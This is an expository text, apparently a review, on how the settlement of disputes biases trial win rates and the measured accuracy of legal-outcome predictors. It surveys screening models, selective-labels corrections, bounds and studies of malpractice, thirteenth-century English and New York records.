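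Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, proved that a screening model can produce any win rate. Suppose plaintiffs are certain to win three-quarters of cases and have a 90% chance in the rest, and only defendants know which cases are which. The plaintiff's best demand is $110,000. Defendants with a 90% chance of losing expect a trial to cost $100,000, so they refuse, and plaintiffs win 90% of trials even though defendants have all the private information. Hylton's figure of less than half therefore needs a further assumption. His 2000 model assumes that courts usually clear careful defendants and err equally often in both directions. Even without that assumption, when defendants are the informed side, plaintiffs win a smaller share of trials than they would if every case went to trial (97.5% in this example).

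Shavell also showed that, for any given win rate at trial, the settled cases could have had any other win rate if they had gone to trial. The table shows this for four sets of cases. In each set, the two kinds of case are equally common and the award and costs are the same as before.

| Informed side | Plaintiff's chance in the two kinds of case | Win rate at trial | Win rate the settled cases would have had | Win rate if every case went to trial |
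|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | 20% and 80% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Plaintiff | 20% and 80% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Defendant | 50% and 80% | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Plaintiff | 20% and 50% | 50% | 20% | 35% |

Gelbach found that any win rate is possible even with nearly perfect forecasts. This is evidence against Shavell's belief that the tendency towards 50% in Priest and Klein's model came from giving both sides accurate information of the same quality. In a set of 100 disputes, for example, both sides might know who would win 98 of them and settle those. In one more, each side is certain that it will lose, so they settle that too. In the last, each side is certain that it will win, so they go to trial. The plaintiff's real chance of winning that last kind of dispute can be anything, and it alone determines the win rate. If such disputes become rarer, the parties' forecasts become almost perfect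 as a group, but the win rate does not change.

### Can a change in the win rate still reveal a change in the law?

Klerman and Lee argued in 2014 that selection shrinks a change in the win rate without hiding it, and their argument also covers disputes in which one side knows more. Suppose defendants are the informed side, and a new statute raises the plaintiff's chance of winning from 80% to 90% in strong cases and from 20% to 30% in weak ones. The plaintiff's demand rises to $100,000, the weak cases still go to trial, and the win rate at trial rises from 20% to 30%. Klerman and Lee proved, for screening models, signaling models, and Priest and Klein's own model, that under certain conditions a "sufficiently more pro-plaintiff" legal standard raises the win rate. They also found that the rise would often be large enough to detect in a sample of reasonable size.

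Klerman and Lee know of one direct test. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue reasoned that workers who lose their jobs in a recession have trouble finding new ones, and so bring weaker discrimination suits than they would in a stronger economy. If selection hid every change in the quality of cases, the win rate at trial would have stayed the same during recessions, but it fell. This evidence supports Klerman and Lee, although Siegelman and Donohue had a reason from outside the court records to expect weaker suits.

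A more generous law raises plaintiffs' chances in the cases that go to trial, but it also changes which cases go to trial. Gelbach objects that Klerman and Lee's conditions prevent these two effects from working against each other. Gelbach illustrates the problem with a screening model in which the defendant's case can be of three kinds. The table below gives a numerical example with 12 disputes and the usual award and costs.

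| | Disputes with a 20% chance | With a 50% chance | With an 80% chance | Plaintiff's best demand | Win rate at trial | Win rate if every case went to trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old law | 4 | 4 | 4 | $90,000 | 35% | 50% |
| New law A | 1 | 5 | 6 | $90,000 | 45% | 62.5% |
| New law B | 1 | 7 | 4 | $60,000 | 20% | 57.5% |

Both new laws help plaintiffs, but under law B their win rate at trial drops from 35% to 20% because there are now seven disputes in the middle. If the plaintiff cuts her demand from $90,000 to $60,000, she gives up $30,000 in each of the four strongest disputes, or $120,000 in all. But she gains $20,000 by avoiding trial in each of the seven middling disputes, or $140,000. She therefore makes the lower demand, the middling disputes settle, and only the weakest dispute goes to trial.

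The two arguments make different assumptions about how a new law changes the mix of disputes. Klerman and Lee assume the monotone likelihood ratio property: the stronger a group of cases, the larger the factor by which its size changes. Law A satisfies this property, since the three groups change by factors of 0.25, 1.25 and 1.5. Law B does not, because the middle group grows by a factor of 1.75 and the strongest group stays the same size. Gelbach thinks a researcher can fairly assume only that disputes have moved up the scale (first-order stochastic dominance), which is true of both laws. Klerman and Lee accept that this weaker assumption does not guarantee their result, but they treat the exception as a side issue.

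For Priest and Klein's model, Klerman and Lee instead assume that the distribution of disputes is log-concave, which means roughly that it has one peak and that its tails shrink at least exponentially. The bell curve is log-concave. Gelbach replies that Student's t distribution with 50 degrees of freedom looks almost identical to the bell curve but is not log-concave, and that nobody can observe how case quality is distributed. The example is weaker than it sounds, because this t distribution breaks the condition only more than seven units from its centre, where there are practically no disputes. Log-concavity is also only a sufficient condition for Klerman and Lee's result, so the result may still hold without it. Gelbach's three-kind example is more damaging because the win rate in it does move the wrong way, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

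A change in damages is harder still to interpret, and Klerman and Lee conclude that its effect on the win rate is ambiguous. If law B stays in force and the award rises from $100,000 to $150,000, the plaintiff does better with a high demand that only the defendants most likely to lose will pay. The middling disputes go back to trial, and the win rate rises from 20% to 46%, although no plaintiff's chance of winning has changed.

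### Working backwards from a set of judgments

If plaintiffs won 500 of 1,000 tried cases, Priest and Klein's model would suggest that these were the close cases and that the settled ones were a mixture of very strong and very weak claims. But the last two rows of the first table have the same 50% win rate, with settled cases much stronger than the tried ones in one row and much weaker in the other. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the win rate alone how the settled cases differed from the tried ones, and a rate of 20% or 80% would be no more informative.

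In a simple screening or signaling model, the direction of the selection effect depends on which side has the better information, but real disputes are rarely so simple. Klerman and colleagues give the example of a dismissed employee who sues for discrimination. She may know more about how her supervisor treated her, while the employer knows more about how her work compared with that of her colleagues, and both matter to the result. In American litigation the parties must also exchange evidence before trial. Joel Sobel showed in 1989 that if both sides had to reveal everything before they bargained, private information would no longer prevent any settlements. Asymmetric information can therefore explain trials only where some information stays private after that exchange, such as what the driver remembers doing with his phone.

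The bargaining rules are artificial too. Gelbach notes that a defendant who refuses an offer in a screening model cannot make a counteroffer, although he would often benefit from making one. The models also assign one side the right to make the offer. That right is worth money, so real parties would compete for it.

Researchers also cannot easily tell from the data which theory applies. Gelbach proved that a version of Priest and Klein's model in which costs and stakes vary from case to case can reproduce the trials and win rates of any of the other models. Even a researcher who knew the costs, the stakes, the trial rate and the win rate could seldom rule out the Landes-Posner-Gould condition. If 10% of disputes went to trial, one of Gelbach's tests would reject the condition only if the extra cost of a trial exceeded 90% of what the plaintiff stood to win. Researchers can learn more from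 how win rates and trial rates vary together across many kinds of case. Chang and Hubbard compared the theories using about half a million observations from Taiwan and found evidence that mostly favoured Priest and Klein. A researcher who has only one set of judgments and its win rate needs other evidence, such as files that describe the settled cases, to determine the direction of selection.

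## What selection does to a predictor's score

The parties decide which disputes go to trial, and so which cases researchers can use to test a predictor. The predictor's score on tried cases can therefore differ from its score on all disputes, even if the predictor and the law stay the same. Researchers can correct the difference fairly easily if the parties acted on facts the predictor also has. If the parties acted on facts only they knew, a correction needs assumptions that nobody can check against the tried cases.

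### The same predictor on different cases

Suppose people file 1,000 disputes like the cyclist's. If all of them went to trial, plaintiffs would win 90% of the 400 strong disputes, 50% of the 200 close ones and 10% of the 400 weak ones. As in Priest and Klein's model, close cases are the most likely to reach trial. Thirty percent of them do, compared with 5% of the strong and weak ones, so the courts try 60 close cases, 20 strong ones and 20 weak ones. The other 900 end without a trial.

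The predictor identifies which of the three kinds each dispute is from the court file, and it puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. These are the true chances, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated, and no model with the same facts could do better. If all 1,000 disputes went to trial, it would correctly predict 360 strong cases, 100 close ones and 360 weak ones, for an accuracy of 82%. Of the 100 cases that the courts try, it correctly predicts 18 strong ones, 30 close ones and 18 weak ones, for an accuracy of 66%.

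| Cases in the test set | Accuracy | Accuracy of a base-rate guess | AUC (a tie counts as half) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 disputes | 82% | 50% | 0.88 | 0.122 |
| The 100 tried cases | 66% | 50% | 0.76 | 0.186 |
| The 900 disputes that end without a trial | 84% | 50% | 0.89 | 0.115 |
| Only the 400 weak disputes | 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.090 |

All three measures are worse on the tried cases because close cases are harder to predict, and they make up 60% of tried cases but only 20% of all disputes. A close case adds 0.25 to the sum of squared errors on average, and a strong or weak one adds 0.09. A researcher could not detect this effect from the tried cases alone. Plaintiffs win half of the tried cases and would win half of all disputes if every dispute were tried, and the predictor is perfectly calibrated in both sets.

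Selection can also improve a score. The last row of the table shows what would happen if only weak disputes reached trial, which is possible when defendants know more than plaintiffs. Accuracy rises to 90%, but always predicting a loss for the plaintiff does just as well. AUC falls to 0.50 because the predictor gives every case the same probability and so cannot rank them.

These figures are long-run averages. In a single sample of 100 tried cases, chance alone would often move the measured accuracy five points up or down.

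Differences in case mix also mislead people who compare courts. In *Runaway Judges?*, Helland and Tabarrok found large gaps between American judges and juries in average awards and plaintiff win rates. They traced most of the difference to the kinds of cases each hears, so raw averages are weak evidence of how a judge and a jury would decide the same case.

### How tried cases can favour the wrong model

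Selection can lower one model's score more than another's, which matters even to a researcher who only wants to choose the better of the two. Suppose model A correctly predicts 90% of the clear cases (strong or weak) and 50% of the close ones. Model B also analyses the witness statements, which helps it in close cases but sometimes misleads it in clear ones, so it correctly predicts 80% of the clear cases and 65% of the close ones.

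In the full set of 1,000 disputes, 80% are clear, and A leads by 82% to 77%. Among the tried cases, only 40% are clear, and B leads by 71% to 66%. An insurer that chose B because of its score on tried cases would make about 50 more mistakes per 1,000 claims than if it had chosen A. A leads by 10 points on clear cases and B by 15 points on close ones, so B scores higher whenever close cases make up more than 40% of the test set.

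### When the parties act on facts outside the record

In the example above, the parties chose between settlement and trial based only on whether a case was strong, close or weak, which was information the predictor also had. Now suppose that 400 disputes all look strong on paper because the police reported in each that the van was speeding. The plaintiff would win 360 of them. In the other 40, the driver has a dashcam video showing that he kept to the speed limit. The video is not in the court file, and the plaintiff does not have it.

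Only 5% of the disputes without a video (18) go to trial, but drivers with a video are much more willing to fight, and half of their disputes (20) do. The courts therefore try 38 cases, and plaintiffs win 18 of them, or 47%. A model calibrated on the tried cases will give every plaintiff in this group a 47% chance of winning, although plaintiffs would win 90% of the disputes if all of them went to trial.

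The two examples differ in what selection changes. When it depends on recorded features, it changes the mix of cases in the test set but leaves the chance of winning for any given record as it was. When it depends on unrecorded facts that also affect the result, it changes that chance as well. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, express this as a difference between two probabilities:

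P(win | record) and P(win | record, tried)

A model trained on tried cases learns the probability on the right. In the set of 1,000 disputes, the two probabilities are equal for each kind of case, but in the video example they are 90% and 47%. De-Arteaga and her colleagues were writing about selective labels, which are outcomes recorded only when an earlier human decision allowed them to occur. Verdicts fit that description because they occur only when the parties decide not to settle.

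The wrong model will also score better on the test set. On the 38 tried cases, a predictor that gives every plaintiff a 90% chance has a Brier score of 0.43, far worse than the 0.25 of a predictor that gives everyone 47%. On all 400 disputes, the first predictor would score much better, 0.09 against 0.27, but a researcher who has only the tried cases cannot see this.

### Weighting each tried case by its trial rate

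If the parties chose only on recorded features, researchers can undo the change in the mix. They give each tried case a weight equal to one divided by the trial rate among disputes with the same record, a method called inverse-probability weighting. In the set of 1,000 disputes, each tried strong or weak case stands for 20 disputes, since 1/0.05 is 20, and each tried close case stands for 3.33. The weighted accuracy is

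(36 × 20 + 30 × 3.33) / (40 × 20 + 60 × 3.33) = 820 / 1,000 = 82%

which is the accuracy on all disputes. Here 36 is the number of clear cases that the predictor got right, out of 40, and 30 is the number of close ones, out of 60. The same weights put model A back ahead of model B, at 82% to 77%.

To compute the weights, a researcher must know how many disputes of each kind never reached trial. Court dockets can provide these counts for filed suits, but published opinions cannot. The correction also makes the result less precise. Forty clear cases now carry 80% of the weight, so the 100 tried cases give about as much precision as 60 equally weighted ones. If no strong disputes had gone to trial, weighting could not correct for their absence.

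Weighting can also adjust for a target population that differs from the one that produced the test cases. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine the two adjustments in one formula:

Expected error in the target population = average of [ pT(x)/pS(x) × D/π(x) × L ]

The average runs over all disputes in the population that produced the test data. L is the predictor's error on a case, D is 1 if the case has a known outcome and 0 otherwise, and π(x) is the chance that a case with record x gets a known outcome. The ratio pT(x)/pS(x) is how many times as common such records are in the target population as in the test population. If an insurer's claims are 10% strong, 10% close and 80% weak, weak cases are twice as common as in the set of 1,000 disputes, so a tried weak case counts for 40 instead of 20. The predictor's expected accuracy on the insurer's claims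 is 86%.

Ulichney and Coston improve on the plain formula by also estimating the predictor's expected error for each kind of record, which makes the result less sensitive to mistakes in the weights. They tested the method on intensive-care records from several American hospitals, where a laboratory result exists only if a clinician ordered the test. When they simulated the outcomes, so that they knew the right answer, their estimate had the least bias in hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original hospital. Methods that corrected only for which patients were tested, or only for differences between hospitals, could be far from the right answer.

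The method requires four assumptions. Among cases with the same record, whether the outcome is known must be unrelated to what it is. Cases with the same record must have the same chances of each outcome in both populations. Every kind of record must have some chance of producing a known outcome, and the two populations must overlap enough. Ulichney and Coston note that the first two assumptions are not directly testable from data.

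The video example violates the first assumption. The trial rate for strong-looking disputes is 38 in 400, or 9.5%, so each tried case gets the same weight of about 10.5, and the weighted win rate is still 47%. If the researcher knew which drivers had a video, the weights would be 20 for cases without one and 2 for cases with one, and the weighted win rate would be the correct 90%. In simulations by Ulichney and Coston, every method tested became more biased as selection depended more on a hidden variable that also affected the outcome.

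### Modelling the parties' choice

The economist James Heckman's 1979 correction is the best-known way to deal with hidden factors. It uses one equation for whether a dispute goes to trial and another for the quantity of interest, such as the size of the award. Each equation includes an unseen factor that follows a bell curve, and the two factors may be correlated. For example, whatever makes a defendant unusually willing to fight may also make the award unusually small.

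A researcher begins by estimating every dispute's chance of trial from its recorded features, using both settled and tried disputes. For a dispute with a trial chance of t, the average unseen push towards trial among the cases that do get there is

λ = φ(z)/t

where z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share t of the curve below it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. If the chance of trial is 30%, λ is 1.16 standard deviations, and if it is 5%, λ is 2.06, because only an unusually strong push brings such a case to trial. The researcher then explains the awards in tried cases by their recorded features and λ together. Suppose the unseen part of an award has a standard deviation of $20,000 and a correlation of −0.5 with the push towards trial. Awards at trial are then about $11,600 too low in the 30% group and $20,600 too low in the 5% group. The regression estimates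 this pattern from the data and removes it.

The correction needs the recorded features of settled disputes, which are seldom available. Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, explain that it also requires either a variable that affects the chance of settlement but not the quality of the case, or the assumption that the unseen factors are jointly normal (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve). A crowded court calendar might be such a variable, if delay persuades people to settle without weakening the evidence. Without such a variable, λ is only a curved function of features already in the regression, so the correction depends entirely on the curve having exactly the right shape. Helland and Yoon add that the theory of litigation rarely suggests a believable candidate. The normal assumption would fit the video example badly, since a driver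 either has a video or does not.

Hylton and Kim (2023), in *Trial Selection and Estimating Damages Equations*, propose a method for researchers who have only court opinions and know nothing about the settled cases. They start from the Landes-Posner-Gould condition, leave out settlement costs, and rearrange it to give a minimum award:

A case goes to court if v > (Cp + Cd)/(Pp − Pd)

Here v is the award. If the two sides' costs total $20,000 and their forecasts differ by 20 percentage points, only disputes over more than $100,000 go to court, and a dispute over $60,000 settles. The sample is therefore truncated, with cases below the threshold missing altogether. Nobody can observe the thresholds, so Hylton and Kim let each one depend on features of the opinion and a random error. They then choose the parameter values that make the observed awards most probable, given that each award exceeded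 its threshold.

They applied the method to 136 appeal decisions about wrongful deaths in Louisiana between 1901 and 1950. They used the number of lawyers and the length of the opinion to represent litigation costs. They used the type of liability, whether the defendant blamed the person who died, and who had won at trial to represent the gap between the parties' forecasts. An ordinary regression found that courts awarded $4,006 more for the death of a white person than for that of a black person, after allowing for wages, occupation, sex and whether the plaintiff was a widow with children. With the correction, the gap was $6,152. One would expect the correction to widen the gap if many of the missing cases were small claims by black families. But the corrected figure has a standard error of $1,185, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about $3,800 to $8,500 and includes the uncorrected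 estimate.

Hylton and Kim call the application largely a "proof of concept", and its assumptions are demanding. They assume that both sides are too optimistic, which excludes disputes that reach court because one side knows more. They also assume that the parties consider only the current stage of the case and that the two random errors are jointly normal. At least one award in the sample is zero, although under the theory a case reaches court only if its award exceeds a positive threshold. The method estimates the size of awards, and Hylton and Kim leave outcomes with limited values, such as a win or a loss, to later research. The method therefore can't yet correct the score of a model that predicts who will win.

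### How far bounds can go without a model

A researcher who doesn't trust any model of how parties choose whether to go to trial can still calculate bounds on a predictor's accuracy across all disputes. In the set of 1,000 disputes, the predictor was right about 66 of the 100 tried cases. If it would have been wrong about all 900 others, its accuracy would be 66/1,000, or 6.6%. If it would have been right about all of them, its accuracy would be 966/1,000, or 96.6%. Without further assumptions, its accuracy could be anywhere in between. The economist Charles Manski developed these worst-case bounds for data with missing outcomes. The distance between them equals the share of cases without an outcome, here 90 points, and collecting more years of trials would not shrink it.

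A researcher can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much the untried cases differ from the tried ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) provides methods for computing a predictor's possible scores under such limits. Suppose that, among disputes with the same record, the untried ones would have a win rate within 10 percentage points of the tried ones. The predictor's accuracy on all 1,000 disputes must then lie between 73% and 91%.

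The result depends heavily on the limit chosen. In the video example, a 10-point limit would put the win rate for all strong-looking disputes between 38% and 56%. The true rate is 90%, because plaintiffs would have won 94% of the untried cases, compared with 47% of the tried ones. Rambachan and colleagues therefore also report how large the difference would have to be to overturn a conclusion. They analysed personal loan applications at a large Australian bank, which could observe repayment only for applicants who received a loan. A standard analysis suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated the "breakdown" level, the size of the hidden difference at which this gap in accuracy would vanish, so that readers can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

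*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) covers data in which the test cases include every factor behind selection, but the researcher has full population data for only some of those factors. A legal example would be a set of opinions that states the size of each claim, when researchers know only the average size and spread of all claims. For each test case, the method assumes whichever value of the partly known factor would make such a case most common, which gives an upper limit on the predictor's expected error. In tests with simulated selection from a large American health database, the limit held in 97% of cases. Weighting by the fully known factors gave a figure at least as high as the true error in 82%. The comparison is a little unfair to weighting, which aims at the true error, so even a good estimate would often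 fall slightly below it. The method would not help with the dashcam video, which is not in the data at all.

### Trimming trials that another rule would have settled

Helland and Yoon's bounds come from a study of Florida, which from 1980 to 1985 made the losing side in medical malpractice cases pay the winner's legal fees. This is called the English rule. Under the American rule, each side pays its own. Awards at trial averaged about $360,000 more under the English rule. James Hughes and Edward Snyder had attributed increases like this to better cases, using Heckman's correction to adjust for selection. But the English rule may also bring different cases to trial. Of the claims that plaintiffs did not drop, 25.8% went to trial under the English rule and 20.5% under the American rule.

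Helland and Yoon assume that the English rule only turns settlements into trials, never the reverse. Trials under the English rule then include cases that would have gone to trial under either rule and cases that would otherwise have settled. The second group makes up (25.8 − 20.5)/25.8, or about 20%, of those trials. Nobody knows which cases these are, so Helland and Yoon calculate the two extremes. If these cases had the highest awards, removing the top 20% of awards gives the lowest possible average for the cases that would go to trial under either rule. Removing the bottom 20% gives the highest possible average.

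The average award for these cases under the English rule was therefore between $420,813 and $1,166,449, compared with $570,414 under the American rule. The English rule could have lowered the average by about $150,000 or raised it by about $596,000. Its effect on the median is clearer, since the median rose by at least $109,567.

The result depends on the assumption that the English rule pushes cases only towards trial, which Helland and Yoon accept is untestable. This assumption follows from the Landes-Posner-Gould condition and from most models with asymmetric information. But the English rule also makes trial riskier, so risk-averse parties may settle more often. Hughes and Snyder's data showed more settlement under the English rule, although Helland and Yoon found the opposite even after imitating their choice of cases. The method also requires the date of an injury to be unrelated to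 the strength of the claim. Helland and Yoon saw signs that plaintiffs had timed their filings around the changes in the law, so they excluded claims from injuries within a year before each change.

Plaintiffs can also respond to the rule by dropping fewer claims. *Multilevel Selection in Litigation Data* (Helland and Yoon, 2018) therefore extends the method to cases that pass through two filters, which required trimming about 24% of the trials instead of 20%. Helland and Yoon's conclusions about trial awards held, but their finding that settlements were larger under the English rule became uncertain. The paper concludes that some of Hughes and Snyder's results may not survive the most extreme forms of selection.

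Someone testing a predictor could use trimming in the same way. Suppose a predictor is right about 66 of 100 trials held under a new rule, and 20 of the 100 cases would have settled under the old one. Its accuracy on the other 80 must lie between 46/80 and 66/80, or 57.5% and 82.5%. That range is much narrower than 6.6% to 96.6%, but it applies only to cases that would go to trial under both rules, not to disputes that would always settle.

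### Filling in the missing results

Another approach, called prediction-powered inference, is to use the predictor's own forecasts as results for the untried disputes and correct them by its average error on the tried cases. In the video example this would make a good forecast worse. The predictor gives all 400 plaintiffs a 90% chance, but its forecasts are 43 points too high on average in the tried cases, so the correction lowers the estimate for everyone to 47%. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a similar failure with house prices. When expensive houses were more likely than cheap ones to have a recorded price, every version of the method gave biased estimates, and so did an ordinary analysis of the recorded prices.

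De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in missing outcomes only for cases on which human decision-makers almost always agree. They studied calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the data showed whether a child later left the home, but only for calls that staff had investigated. When the chance of an investigation was under 5%, they accepted the staff's judgment and recorded that the child had stayed at home. In law, this would mean counting a claim as a plaintiff win if insurers almost always pay claims like it in full. That would supply outcomes for some of the cases that never reach trial, for which weighting is useless. But it works only if the people who agree are right, and an insurer may pay a weak claim because a trial would cost more.

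Experts can also estimate a case's counterfactual outcome, the result it would have had if it had passed the filter. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for hospital patients whose recovery nobody could observe because of earlier treatment decisions. It scores the model on patients whose outcome is certain, and separately against experts' estimates for the rest. Lawyers could do the same for settled disputes, but their forecasts are often poorly calibrated, so a model that matched them might still be wrong about what a court would do.

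### When a user is certain to go to trial

All these corrections assume that the target population includes disputes that settle. For users who will definitely go to trial, the tried cases may seem to be the right test set without correction. In credit scoring, treating the cases with known outcomes as the whole population is called the "known good-bad" approach. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, warn that this approach can be highly misleading when people will use the model on a different population. The warning applies to users bound for trial only if they belong to a different population from the tried cases.

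On the morning of a trial, after both sides have refused each other's last offer, a lawyer often does not need a forecast that represents all disputes. If her case comes from the set of 1,000 disputes, the predictor's accuracy for cases like hers is 66%, and model B is the better choice. If it is one of the 400 strong-looking disputes, her client has a 47% chance of winning. The defendant's refusal to settle is evidence that he may have a video, and a model calibrated on tried cases already allows for that. Weighting the cases to represent all disputes would make its forecast worse.

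But a user can be certain to go to trial for other reasons. Suppose an advocacy group wants a court precedent and will refuse every offer. Its case will go to trial whether or not the driver has a video, so its refusal to settle is not evidence about the video. If its case is typical of the 400, it has a 90% chance of winning, and the 47% forecast is far too low. Tried cases are the right test set only for users who reach trial the same way those litigants did.

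Most people need a forecast before they know whether there will be a trial. The cyclist with a settlement offer wants to know her chance of winning if she refuses. At that point her case belongs with all the disputes in which someone receives an offer, including those that will settle. If her case looks like the 400, her chance is 90%. If negotiations then fail in the usual way, it falls to 47%, because 20 of the 38 defendants who go to trial have a video. She needs the 90% figure to judge the offer and the 47% figure to prepare for court.

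The predictor may also change which cases go to trial. If both sides use it, they will agree more often and so settle more disputes, especially the clear ones, whether strong or weak. Suppose the trial rate falls from 5% to 1% for clear disputes and from 30% to 20% for close ones. The courts then try 8 clear cases and 40 close ones, and the predictor is right about only 57% of them, down from 66%. Its score from past trials would therefore overstate its accuracy, even for users who are certain to go to trial.

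Researchers therefore need to decide who will use a forecast, and when, before they choose or weight the test cases. A litigation funder, for example, may want a score for a group of disputes that no court selected. If the funder considers only the 400 strong disputes in the set of 1,000, the predictor will be right 90% of the time but will give them all the same probability, so it can't help the funder choose among them.

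## Studies that could compare settled and tried cases

Checking any correction for selection requires knowing how settled disputes would have ended in court, which researchers almost never know. In a few unusual sets of records, however, someone judged the merits of both settled and tried cases or recorded the settlement amounts. Two studies of such records found that stronger claims were more likely to settle. A third, of settlement amounts in New York, found almost no difference between settled and tried cases.

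### Doctors who read the claim files

A malpractice insurer keeps a file on each claim, whether or not it goes to trial. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had doctors read a random sample of 1,452 closed files from five American insurers. A reviewer from the relevant specialty spent about an hour and a half on each file, then rated from 1 to 6 how likely it was that a medical error had caused the patient's injury. A rating of 4 or more counted as an error.

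| | Claims with an error | Claims without an error |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 889 | 515 |
| Ended in a trial verdict | 91 (10%) | 117 (23%) |
| Plaintiff won, among verdicts | 39 (43%) | 11 (9%) |
| Plaintiff received money, among claims that ended without a verdict | 614 (77%) | 134 (34%) |

Claims without an error were more than twice as likely to reach a verdict as claims with one. Claims with an error made up 63% of all claims but 44% of those tried. This supports the trial selection hypothesis, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes. Klerman and Lee call this evidence perhaps the best test of the hypothesis.

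A model trained on these verdicts would estimate that malpractice plaintiffs win 24% of the time (50 of 208). Weighting each group properly, by the method described earlier, raises the figure to 31%. Even that is probably too low, because it assumes the error claims that went to trial were as strong as the ones that settled. Insurers paid 77% of the error claims that ended without a verdict, but plaintiffs won only 43% of the error claims that juries decided.

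Studdert and Mello (2007), in *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, found that a trial verdict was the strongest predictor that a claim with merit would go unpaid. They suggest that patients harmed by errors fare poorly before juries. But if insurers pay when an error is easy to prove and fight when it is hard to prove, injured patients will lose many trials even before fair juries. We cannot tell from the verdicts alone which explanation is right.

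The study's main weakness is that the reviewers knew how each claim had ended. A doctor who sees that the insurer paid may be quicker to find an error. Insurers paid most of the claims that ended without a verdict, while most plaintiffs lost at trial, so hindsight could make settled claims look stronger than tried ones even if they were not. This bias should matter most in doubtful cases, but the differences between the groups hardly changed when Studdert and colleagues removed the claims that reviewers had rated as close.

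The reviewers also sometimes disagreed. On 148 files that two doctors read independently, their agreement on whether there was an error had a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For missed or delayed diagnoses, kappa was only 0.42. Random disagreement of this kind would make a real difference between the groups look smaller, so it cannot explain the difference in the table.

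### Verdicts in cases that had already settled

In thirteenth-century England, victims of crime or their relatives usually prosecuted the offender themselves, and they could accept money to drop the case. Royal judges visited each county only every few years, which left plenty of time to settle. From 1239, the judges sent most settled and abandoned prosecutions to a jury anyway. They could do this without the victim's help because jurors were local men who were expected to know the facts before they came to court.

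One such case came before the judges in Bedfordshire in 1247. John son of Benedict had caught Ivo Quarel and some others fishing without permission. Ivo struck him on the head with a hatchet, and the men took him by boat to Ivo's house, dragged him in through a window and put a blanket and linen on him so that he would look like a thief. John and the men later settled, but the jurors told the judges about both the attack and the settlement, and Ivo had to promise the king forty marks, or about $40,000 in 2011 money.

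*The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* (Klerman, 2012) uses these records to compare verdicts in settled and tried cases. The table covers the 240 prosecutions from 1239 to 1263 for which the records show both the verdict and how the prosecution ended.

| How the prosecution ended | Cases | Innocent | Partly guilty | Guilty as charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim dropped it | 57 | 74% | 5% | 21% |
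| Parties settled | 60 | 10% | 8% | 82% |
| Victim took it to trial | 123 | 33% | 30% | 37% |

Klerman and Lee's 2025 review swaps the two main figures and gives 82% for the tried cases, but Klerman's tables clearly show that the guilty defendants were the ones who settled.

"Partly guilty" means that the jury convicted the defendant of something less than the charge, such as a simple beating instead of a maiming. To allow for these verdicts, Klerman gave Priest and Klein's model two decision standards, one for partial guilt and one for full guilt. Trials should then cluster around both standards, and the cases between them should be unusually common at trial. They were, making up 30% of tried cases and 8% of settled ones.

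A model trained on the 123 tried cases would put the chance of a full conviction at 37%. That would be far too high for the dropped cases and far too low for the settled ones, but these errors partly cancel out, so the estimate would seem only slightly below the 45% of defendants whom juries fully convicted across all 240 cases. A defendant deciding whether to settle a case that was not going to be dropped needed a different figure, 52% (95 of 183).

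The theft cases show that a win rate can mislead without the settled cases. Juries found 56% of the tried defendants guilty. Klerman argues that defendants had more to lose than prosecutors could gain, since a convicted man usually paid a fine to the king and the victim received nothing. If so, Priest and Klein's theory predicts that prosecutors will win less than half of trials, and a researcher with only the tried cases would count theft as evidence against it. But juries found 75% of the settled defendants guilty, so settlement had lowered the prosecutors' win rate at trial, as the theory predicts.

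Of 128 cases known to have settled, 68 have no recorded verdict. If all 68 defendants were innocent, only 38% of the defendants who settled would have been guilty as charged, about the same as in the tried cases. Klerman finds this implausible because the clerks carefully recorded innocent verdicts in dropped cases. The judges also came from outside the county, so they could hardly have known which defendants were guilty and sent those to a jury. In another 100 cases, the records do not show whether the parties settled or the victim gave up.

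Jurors may also have treated a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman answers that this would make sense only if guilty defendants really did settle more often, which is itself a selection effect. That is a good argument that some selection existed, but such jurors could still have made the effect look larger than it was. Klerman's other arguments are stronger. Inferring guilt from settlement would not explain why partial verdicts were more common at trial, and historians think juries of the period tended to shield defendants from laws that jurors found too harsh.

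The data cannot show which theory of selection is right, which Klerman calls "somewhat disappointing". Guilty defendants may have settled because they had more at stake than their accusers. But defendants also usually knew better than their accusers what had happened, and models in which the defendant is better informed predict the same pattern.

The number of trials is harder for Priest and Klein's model to explain. Klerman estimates that about 47% of the cases that victims did not drop went to trial. In simulations of the model where a trial cost more than a settlement, no more than 14% of cases went to trial. The simulated rate came close to Klerman's estimate only when settling cost more. Settling may have cost more in the thirteenth century, because few people hired lawyers and judges fined people who settled.

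### Why New York shows almost no difference

The closing statements that New York lawyers must file show how much each claim settled for but contain no verdicts on the settled cases. Helland and colleagues found that the average settlement was $89,168 and the average court award was $92,534, counting plaintiffs' losses as zero. Plaintiffs won 29% of the adjudicated cases.

To compare the full range of amounts, Helland and colleagues multiplied each positive award by 0.29, so a $100,000 award became an expected award of $29,000. The expected awards were distributed much like the settlements, but formal tests still rejected the hypothesis that the two distributions were the same. They attribute this mainly to settlements clustering at round numbers such as $25,000.

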